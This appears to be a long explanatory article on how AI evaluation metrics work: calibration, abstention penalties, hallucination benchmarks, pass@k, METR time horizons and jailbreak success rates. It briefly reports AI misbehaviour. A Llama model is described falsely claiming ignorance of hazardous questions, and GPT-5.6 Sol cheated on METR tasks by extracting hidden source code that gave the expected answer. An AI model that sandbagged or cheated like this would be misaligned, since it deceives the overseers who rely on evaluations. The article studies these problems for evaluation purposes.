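Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so overconfidence does not harm it. Dividing the rewards of the third model in the table by 3.3 would calibrate the model without changing the selected responses.

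Calibration matters when a decision depends on a probability threshold. Suppose a company replaces its standard answer with a new one only if the reward model gives the new one at least a 90% chance of being better. The calibrated model would approve no new answers, while the overconfident model would approve every new answer it favored, including the fifth of them that are worse than the standard answer. A threshold on the raw reward would be even harder to justify, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt.

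Calibration also matters when a developer adds rewards from different models. Suppose a helpfulness model gives response A a reward 2 higher than response B, and a calibrated safety model gives A a reward 1 lower. The sum favors A by 1. If the safety model were overconfident by a factor of 3.3, it would give A a reward 3.3 lower and the sum would favor B by 1.3, although neither model's ranking had changed. When training uses raw rewards, overconfidence also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because multiplying every reward by 3.3 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty by 3.3.

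## How should a score treat a model that declines to answer?

The company in the last example kept its standard answer unless the reward model was at least 90% sure of the new one. Similarly, a chatbot can say that it doesn't know, and a judge can leave a hard case to a person. Accuracy gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If a metric counts only the answered cases, a system can get a near-perfect score by answering almost nothing.

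### Coverage and selective risk

In selective prediction, a system answers the cases in which its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains on the rest. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / cases answered

Lowering the threshold raises the coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at each coverage.

The table shows how many errors detectors A, B and C from the first section make if each judges only its most confident cases, with the selective risk in brackets. A detector's confidence in its verdict is p if it calls the answer a lie and 1 − p if it calls the answer honest.

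| Cases judged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 1 (100%) | **0** |
| 5 | **0** | 1 (20%) | **0** |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 1 (13%) | **0** |
| 10 | 5 (50%) | **1 (10%)** | 2 (20%) |

C ranks second on accuracy, but it ranks first if each detector skips the two cases in which it is least confident. C has a confidence of 0.6 in its two errors and 0.7 in its correct verdicts, so it skips the errors first. B's only error is its most confident verdict, so B makes that error at every coverage.

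*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes a trade-off in which rejecting more cases lowers both risk and coverage. Risk usually does fall, but this depends on the confidence scores. B's selective risk, for example, rises from 10% to 100% as it answers fewer cases.

### AURC and AUGRC

The most common summary of the curve is the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. When a system answers only a few cases, one error is a large share of its answers. In a test with 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident case adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th.

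They propose dividing by all cases instead of only the answered ones:

generalized risk = wrong answers / all cases

The area under this new curve is called AUGRC. An error on the most confident case now counts only twice as much as an error on the 500th. The next table averages both kinds of risk over the ten possible coverages in the example.

| Detector | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.177 | 0.150 |
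| B | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| C | **0.031** | **0.030** |

C ranks first under both AURC and AUGRC. B ranks last under AURC because of its one very confident error, while A ranks last under AUGRC because it makes five errors.

AUGRC has a simple interpretation. Pick one case at random and let the system answer every case in which it is at least as confident. AUGRC is the probability that a second random case then gets a wrong answer. Let e be the error rate at full coverage, and let AUROC_f be the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. For a large test set,

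AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC_f)

AUGRC never gets worse when a model's accuracy or its confidence ranking improves and the other stays the same. Traub and colleagues show that AURC lacks this property. When they compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the order of the methods on five.

AUGRC seems the better choice for comparing methods before anyone has picked a threshold. AURC emphasizes the top of the ranking, which suits a user who will answer very few cases, but that user could instead look at the selective risk at the intended coverage. Neither area gives credit for a right answer, so a team can't use either one to decide how often its system should answer.

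### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero when

p > k/(1 + k)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining scores 0, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if k is 1, 75% if k is 3, and 90% if k is 9. Plain accuracy sets k at 0, so even a wild guess raises the model's expected score.

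If a model gets R% of the questions right and W% wrong, its score per 100 questions is R − kW. This is a straight line in k, so two models can change order at most once, at

k = (R₁ − R₂) / (W₁ − W₂)

If one model has both more right answers and fewer wrong ones, no penalty can reverse their order.

### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong grading is a major reason models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods.

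The first half of their argument is about pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model that produces only valid statements can also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They prove that, under some conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling the two apart. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

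Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are graded often prevents this. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best policy, no matter how unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use such grading. The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who train and select models to do well on these tests therefore favor models that guess.

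OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns give each model's score per 100 questions at different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | **−4** | **−56** |
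| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | **24** | −51 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly but is wrong almost three times as often. The ranking reverses when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches just 0.04 points. A user would prefer o4-mini only if they wanted even answers with a 4% chance of being right.

Both models score below zero at k = 1, so a model that refused every question would score higher. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. But the test did not include these penalties, and the models might have abstained more often if the instructions had mentioned them.

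The comparison illustrates the argument but can't show that benchmarks caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI's post also says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

### AA-Omniscience

Some newer benchmarks do penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe one from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the models must answer without search tools. Its main metric is

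index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This is the penalized score with k = 1. Partly correct answers and abstentions both score zero. The benchmark also reports the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index with a score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong and had an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so the penalty for wrong answers left it with an index of about −6, ahead of GPT-5.

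Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, drops questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index. We can calculate the share of wrong answers and Carbon's accuracy from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | **68** | 46 | 2 |
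| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 59 | **54** | **45** |

The order changes when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.5. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good, for example when a user can quickly check each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 also scores higher than Fable 5.1 on the index, 48 to 46, although it is less accurate.

Yet another model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

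Sometimes models rank in the same order under both scores. On an earlier 2026 leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 on both accuracy (65% to 61%) and the index (43 to 37). Judging from these figures, Fable 5 also gave slightly fewer wrong answers, so no penalty for wrong answers would put Opus 5 ahead.

### Judges that pass cases to a person

Abstention can also help with oversight. A judge model can decide the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to a person.

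The right penalty depends on what the person's time is worth. Suppose a check by a person costs h and always gives the right verdict, while a wrong verdict from the judge costs L. The judge should decide a case itself when (1 − p)L is less than h, or

p > 1 − h/L

This is the penalty rule with k = L/h − 1. If a check takes five minutes (h = 5) and a wrong verdict wastes 100 minutes (L = 100), k is 19 and the judge should decide only when it is more than 95% sure.

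Choosing a judge by selective risk alone can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a cautious judge decides 50 of 100 cases and gets 95% of those right, while a bolder one decides 90 and gets 90% of those right. The cautious judge makes 2.5 errors and passes 50 cases to a person, while the bolder judge makes nine errors and passes on ten cases. The cautious judge has half the selective risk, but it is the better choice only if avoiding one error is worth more than about six extra human checks.

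A team may also want a guarantee, such as "at most 5% of the judge's own verdicts are wrong." To get one, it can fix the judge's threshold and have people label a random sample of cases. Suppose the judge decides 600 of 1,000 labeled cases and gets 18 wrong. Its observed selective risk is 3%, and the team can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 4.4%, so the guarantee holds at 60% coverage.

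If the team had instead tried 20 thresholds on the same sample and kept the best, a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the upper limit to about 5.5%, too high for the guarantee. The team could avoid this correction by choosing the threshold on one sample and testing it on another. Lower coverage requires more labeled cases. Even a judge that makes no errors must decide 59 labeled cases to support the 5% guarantee, so at 10% coverage the team would need to label about 590.

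The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose the judge decided 600 cases, with 582 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and approved them all. It would meet the 5% limit without detecting any wrong answers. The system as a whole might still work well. If the other 400 cases contained 82 wrong answers, the person would catch 82% of all the wrong answers. A team should therefore report the share of all wrong answers that the judge approves, as well as the selective risk and the coverage.

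The guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample, so if the team trained the stronger model on the judge's verdicts, the team would have to repeat the test on the trained model's answers.

### Rewarding a model for stating its confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as accuracy does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had a model state a confidence q with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty:

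reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There is an obvious way to avoid the penalty, which is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0. This earns exactly 0. If the model instead gives an answer with probability p of being right and states q = p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This is always above zero unless p is 0, and it rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss changes the average reward to

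p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Probability of being right | Average reward, Brier | Average reward, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove a general result for rewards that give a right answer λ points before the penalty. The average reward rises with p as long as λ is larger than the penalty after a right answer minus the penalty after a wrong one, both at stated confidence p. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. For log loss it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is always enough. A larger λ still makes the problem much smaller. With log loss and a λ of 5, a deliberately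 wrong answer scores better on average only when the best attempt has less than about a 2% chance of being right.

The penalized scores above each fix one penalty, while the RLCR reward trains a model for the whole range of penalties at once. Suppose a user relies on an answer only if the stated confidence q is above t, and then gains 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. The ratio of loss to gain is the penalty k = t/(1 − t). Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward.

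Damani and colleagues tested the log-loss problem in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, but it could instead give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier penalty was right 34.4% of the time. The one trained with log loss almost always answered −1 and was never right, yet its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0.00, the best possible score.

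A model that assigns confidence to its own answers can make the task easier by giving answers it can reliably identify as wrong, so its Brier score means little without its accuracy. A detector that judges a fixed set of answers can't do this.

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The "other tests" are six question sets on subjects such as trivia, science and math.

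| Training reward | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | Brier score, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness with credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | **0.21** | **0.03** | **56.2%** | **0.21** |
| RLCR with log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.22 |

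Training with the correctness reward gave the highest accuracy on HotpotQA, by less than a percentage point. But the trained model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), and its Brier score on the other tests was worse than before training. This supports the claim by Kalai and colleagues that right-or-wrong grading encourages overconfidence, at least when the grade is also the training reward.

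Log loss did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues think the risk of collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. When they trained on the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correct answers, the model collapsed into giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

The reward with credit for abstaining gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which creates the same incentives as k = 1. It trains a model only to tell whether it is more or less than 50% sure, so the trained model's poor calibration is not surprising. The team also told this model never to abstain during the test, so the results provide little evidence of how well it abstains.

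Better calibration can come with lower accuracy. In a second experiment, the team trained models on math problems. One version first learned from examples of how to analyze its own uncertainty. On non-math tests, it had a better Brier score than ordinary RLCR (0.24 versus 0.28) but lower accuracy (43.8% versus 50.9%). It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a short warning about this to the instructions raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

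RLCR's calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar questions. When trained on HotpotQA, the model had an ECE of 0.03 on that dataset but 0.21 on the other tests. A team that used the model's stated confidence to decide which cases a person should check would need to reset the threshold for each new kind of question.

### Is the penalty arbitrary?

When a benchmark uses a single penalty for wrong answers, the size of that penalty can determine which model ranks first. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the original AA-Omniscience index, against 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, mainly because of its accuracy. Its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, so it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus got about 31% wrong, and would have ranked above Gemini 3 Pro if the penalty had been more than about 2 points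 per wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which depends on the user and the task. They therefore propose stating the penalty in the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Their paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) The model can then adjust how often it guesses, as a student does in an exam with negative marking.

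To see why this helps, suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 30, and a 20% chance on each of a further 30. The table gives its expected score under four policies.

| Policy | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | **62** | 24 | −280 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 56 | **42** | −70 |
| Answer if more than 90% sure | 38 | 36 | **20** |
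| Adjust to the stated penalty | **62** | **42** | **20** |

Each fixed policy for when to decline scores best under only one of the three penalties, so a benchmark that doesn't state its penalty partly measures whether the developer guessed its size. If the benchmark states the penalty, a single model can adjust to it and score best under all three.

AA-Omniscience's instructions, as reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but the wording shown there does not say how much better. This leaves unclear whether a model that is 30% sure should answer.

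Stating the penalty helps only if models respond to it correctly. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration and suggest testing it by comparing right and wrong answers at several stated thresholds. They do not say whether existing models would pass.

A second objection is that a model can look safe by refusing everything. Such a model would score 0 on the AA-Omniscience index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that no model they tested attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. The ranking also makes some sense at k = 1, because the models that scored below zero gave more wrong answers than right ones.

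The hallucination rate is easier to game, since a model can reach 0% by never answering. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the earlier 2026 leaderboard, at 1%.

Publishing the whole risk-coverage curve solves much of this problem because it shows how many questions a model answers at each level of risk. Drawing the curve normally requires a confidence score for every answer. If a model does not give one, evaluators can run the benchmark several times, state a different penalty for wrong answers each time, and report the shares of right, wrong and missing answers for each run.

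One of those runs should use k = 0, where wrong answers lose no points and abstaining has no advantage. That run shows how much the model can answer, which makes it harder to mistake ignorance for caution. It may also expose false claims of ignorance, like those of the Llama model that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A penalized score gives such a denial the same 0 points as an honest "I don't know."

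## How does the definition of success change a dangerous-capability result?

A model that falsely claims not to know something hazardous looks safe on any test in which evaluators take its answers at face value. Dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to measure how much a model could help someone attack a computer network, for example, or make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide who may use a model and what safeguards it needs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for a model's ability to improve AI systems.

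Most capability scores are success rates, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. The model may get one attempt or a hundred, and a partial solution may earn partial credit or none. These choices can change which of two models looks more dangerous and how close a model seems to be to a threshold.

### One attempt or many

The simplest metric is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If attempts are independent and the model solves task i with probability pᵢ,

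pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose a specialist model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while a generalist model has a 30% chance of solving each task.

| Attempts per task | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **50%** | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | **51%** |
| 10 | 50% | **97%** |

The specialist leads on pass@1, but the generalist leads when each model gets two attempts. The specialist leads again if the user needs ten successes in a row, because it still manages that on half the tasks and the generalist almost never does.

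Pass@k depends on how success is spread over the tasks, so pass@1 alone does not determine it. Putting the specialist's average of 50% into the formula would give a pass@10 of 99.9%, about twice the true figure. Real models fall between the two extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where retrying helped.

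Pass@k is the right metric if the user can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked. Many hacking challenges are like this, because the solver either gets the hidden file or doesn't. But a novice who gets ten conflicting answers about a laboratory procedure and can't check them has to pick one, and a random pick succeeds at the rate of pass@1.

Failures can also be costly. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the whole effort, perhaps because someone notices. A model that succeeds with probability p per attempt will then eventually succeed with probability

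p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For the generalist, this is 81% if d is 0.1 and 46% if d is 0.5. For the specialist, it is 50% for any d above zero, so their ranking reverses at a d of about 0.43.

Whether a score is reported as pass@1 or pass@30 can change which model looks more reliable. Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. The web page *Cybench* summarizes Anthropic's results on 35 of them and gives a pass@1 of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% at pass@30 and that Mythos did so on the first attempt. Both accounts can be correct, because a pass@1 of 100% implies a pass@30 of 100%. But a reader of AI World would conclude that Mythos was more reliable than Opus 4.6, while *Cybench* shows no difference between them.

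Opus 4.5's 89% is also ambiguous. The model might always solve 31 of the 35 challenges and never the other four, or it might solve each one 89% of the time, in which case 30 attempts at each would almost certainly be enough to solve them all at least once. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each challenge on this model, which is enough to tell these two cases apart, so it could report both metrics without running more trials.

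### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and strict scoring gives credit only if the model completes them all. If the model has the same probability of getting each step of a ten-step task right, its chance of completing the task is that probability to the tenth power. The last column shows the average share of steps the model completes if its first mistake ends the attempt.

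| Reliability per step | Whole task completed | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 80% | 11% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 95% | 60% | 76% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a strict score counts it as a success only if the model completes all ten. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% adds 11 percentage points to the strict score, and raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. Steady progress can therefore look like a long period without progress followed by a sudden jump. At 70% per step, the model would finish only 3% of such tasks, and it would fail all 20 tasks in a 20-task test more than half the time.

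Strict scoring and partial credit can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model completes the first nine steps of every ten-step task but always fails the last, while another completes half the tasks and no steps of the others. The first model scores 90% with partial credit and 0% with strict scoring, while the second scores 50% with both. The second model is more dangerous if the user has no relevant skills, but the first is more dangerous if the user can do the last step without help.

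Cybench breaks each challenge into subtasks and reports the share of whole challenges solved without guidance, the share solved with the subtasks as a guide, and the average share of subtasks solved. The guided score is closer to what a knowledgeable person might achieve with the model, provided that person already knows how to divide up the problem.

The Virology Capabilities Test, a common benchmark in biology, asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model called Beam, reports that human experts score 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images. How low this score is for experts depends on how the test is scored.

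Suppose each question on a test has five true-or-false statements and earns credit only if all five answers are right. An expert who judges 73% of the statements correctly would score 21%. A model that knows everything about 30% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 32%, so it would appear to outperform the expert. With credit for each statement, the expert would lead by 73% to 65%. Strict scoring is better if a single mistake ruins an experiment. Partial credit better measures how much the expert or the model knows, but guessing alone earns 50% under partial credit, compared with 3% under strict scoring.

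### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

All-or-nothing scoring was central to a dispute over whether large models acquire abilities without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If a dangerous capability emerged this way, a developer might get no warning before a model crossed a threshold.

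Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps were a "mirage" that appeared only under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. In the table above, for example, the model's reliability per step rises smoothly, and the jump comes from raising it to the tenth power.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) counters that some thresholds are real. It studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric would make a network with too few layers succeed. But the problem is artificial, and a minimum number of layers does little to explain jumps between models that all have more than enough.

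The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that continuous metrics smooth out some of the jumps but not all. In some experiments, training the same network from different random starting points produces two distinct groups of runs, one that learns the skill and one that does not. The average over many runs rises gradually even though each run jumps.

If a jump comes from the metric, log loss can give an earlier warning. When a task has one correct answer and the model's log loss on that whole answer is L, the model writes exactly that answer with probability e^−L. In the ten-step example, an improvement from 50% to 60% per step lowers L from 6.9 to 5.1, which is easy to measure, while the strict score rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%. Extending the trend in L and converting it to a success rate would predict the jump.

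Log loss predicts success less well for a whole benchmark than for a single task, because the average log loss does not determine the average success rate. If the log loss is 0.69 on every task, the model succeeds 50% of the time. If it is 0.01 on half the tasks and 1.37 on the other half, the average is still 0.69, but the model succeeds 62% of the time. Success on agent tasks is even harder to predict from log loss, because these tasks usually have many acceptable solutions, and a model that would solve the task differently can have a high log loss on the one reference solution.

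### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known metric, the time horizon, makes the required reliability explicit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works.

To estimate them, METR times skilled professionals on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For some tasks it relies on an estimate instead. It runs each model several times on every task, scores each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve by minimizing a weighted log loss. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modeling assumptions. For a task of length t, it amounts to

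probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.5 it is a sixteenth.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for six models from METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

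| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Range for 50% | Range for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | **17.4 h** | **3.1 h** | 8.5 to 55.1 h | 1.6 to 6.7 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3 to 60.6 h | 27 to 170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9 to 11.6 h | 52 to 159 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3 to 13.6 h | 32 to 132 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1 to 12.8 h | 24 to 109 min |
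| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 21 to 105 min |

Mythos Preview has the longest 50% and 80% horizons, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro change order. Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini's 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon. We calculate from these horizons that the two models' fitted curves cross at tasks of about 2 hours and 15 minutes, where both succeed about 73% of the time. Gemini does better on shorter tasks and Opus on longer ones.

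The reversal may not be real, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the fit is sensitive to a few surprising failures. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Conversely, METR (2026) acknowledges that improving on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Both drops occur because a single two-parameter curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks.

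METR also tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The fit that best predicted results on held-out task families used a single slope for all models, which makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both horizons always give the same ranking. Because this fit predicted best, the difference between Opus 4.6 and Gemini is more likely to be noise, though a shared slope can predict best overall even if these two models really differ.

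Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the fits on 12 metrics, including proper scoring rules. The shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of them. They improved the predictions further by dropping the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

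A horizon in that flat range should also be unstable, since a small change in the success rate moves it a long way. This may help explain Opus 4.5's results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a record 50% horizon at the model's launch but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. METR has since added tasks and corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The 80% horizon is now 49 minutes, while the 50% horizon has barely changed.

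The growth trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. METR finds very similar growth in the 50% and 80% horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude and that exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fit the data equally well.

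A threshold for automated AI research might look close on tasks that a program can score and much further away on work that a researcher has to assess. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But the models did worse when success required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

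### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on what counts as a pass. METR detected cheating in a larger share of the model's runs than for any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
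|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Excluded | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counts as success | over 270 h | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring what the model demonstrably did, but it may understate the model's capability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Excluding the cheating runs avoids both problems, but it left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

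METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Its conclusion that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold rested on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Cheating also affects other models' horizons. Metavert cites a METR report on February and March 2026, in which reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

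### When can attack success rates be compared?

Researchers test a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings meant to make the model comply with requests it should refuse. The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons between ASRs often don't support the conclusions drawn from them. For a comparison to be valid, it argues, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately.

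One comparison that fails the first condition reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one against the same Llama 2 model. The researchers took one response to each request for the established method, but for the new one they took 392 and used a scoring model to pick the response most likely to count as a success. This is close to comparing pass@392 with pass@1. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the uneven sampling to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

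They repeated part of the experiment and found that the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most sampling settings. The success rate for the best of 49 responses varied much more, because some settings spread the chances of success more evenly across the requests. Those settings made the models more like the generalist above and less like the specialist.

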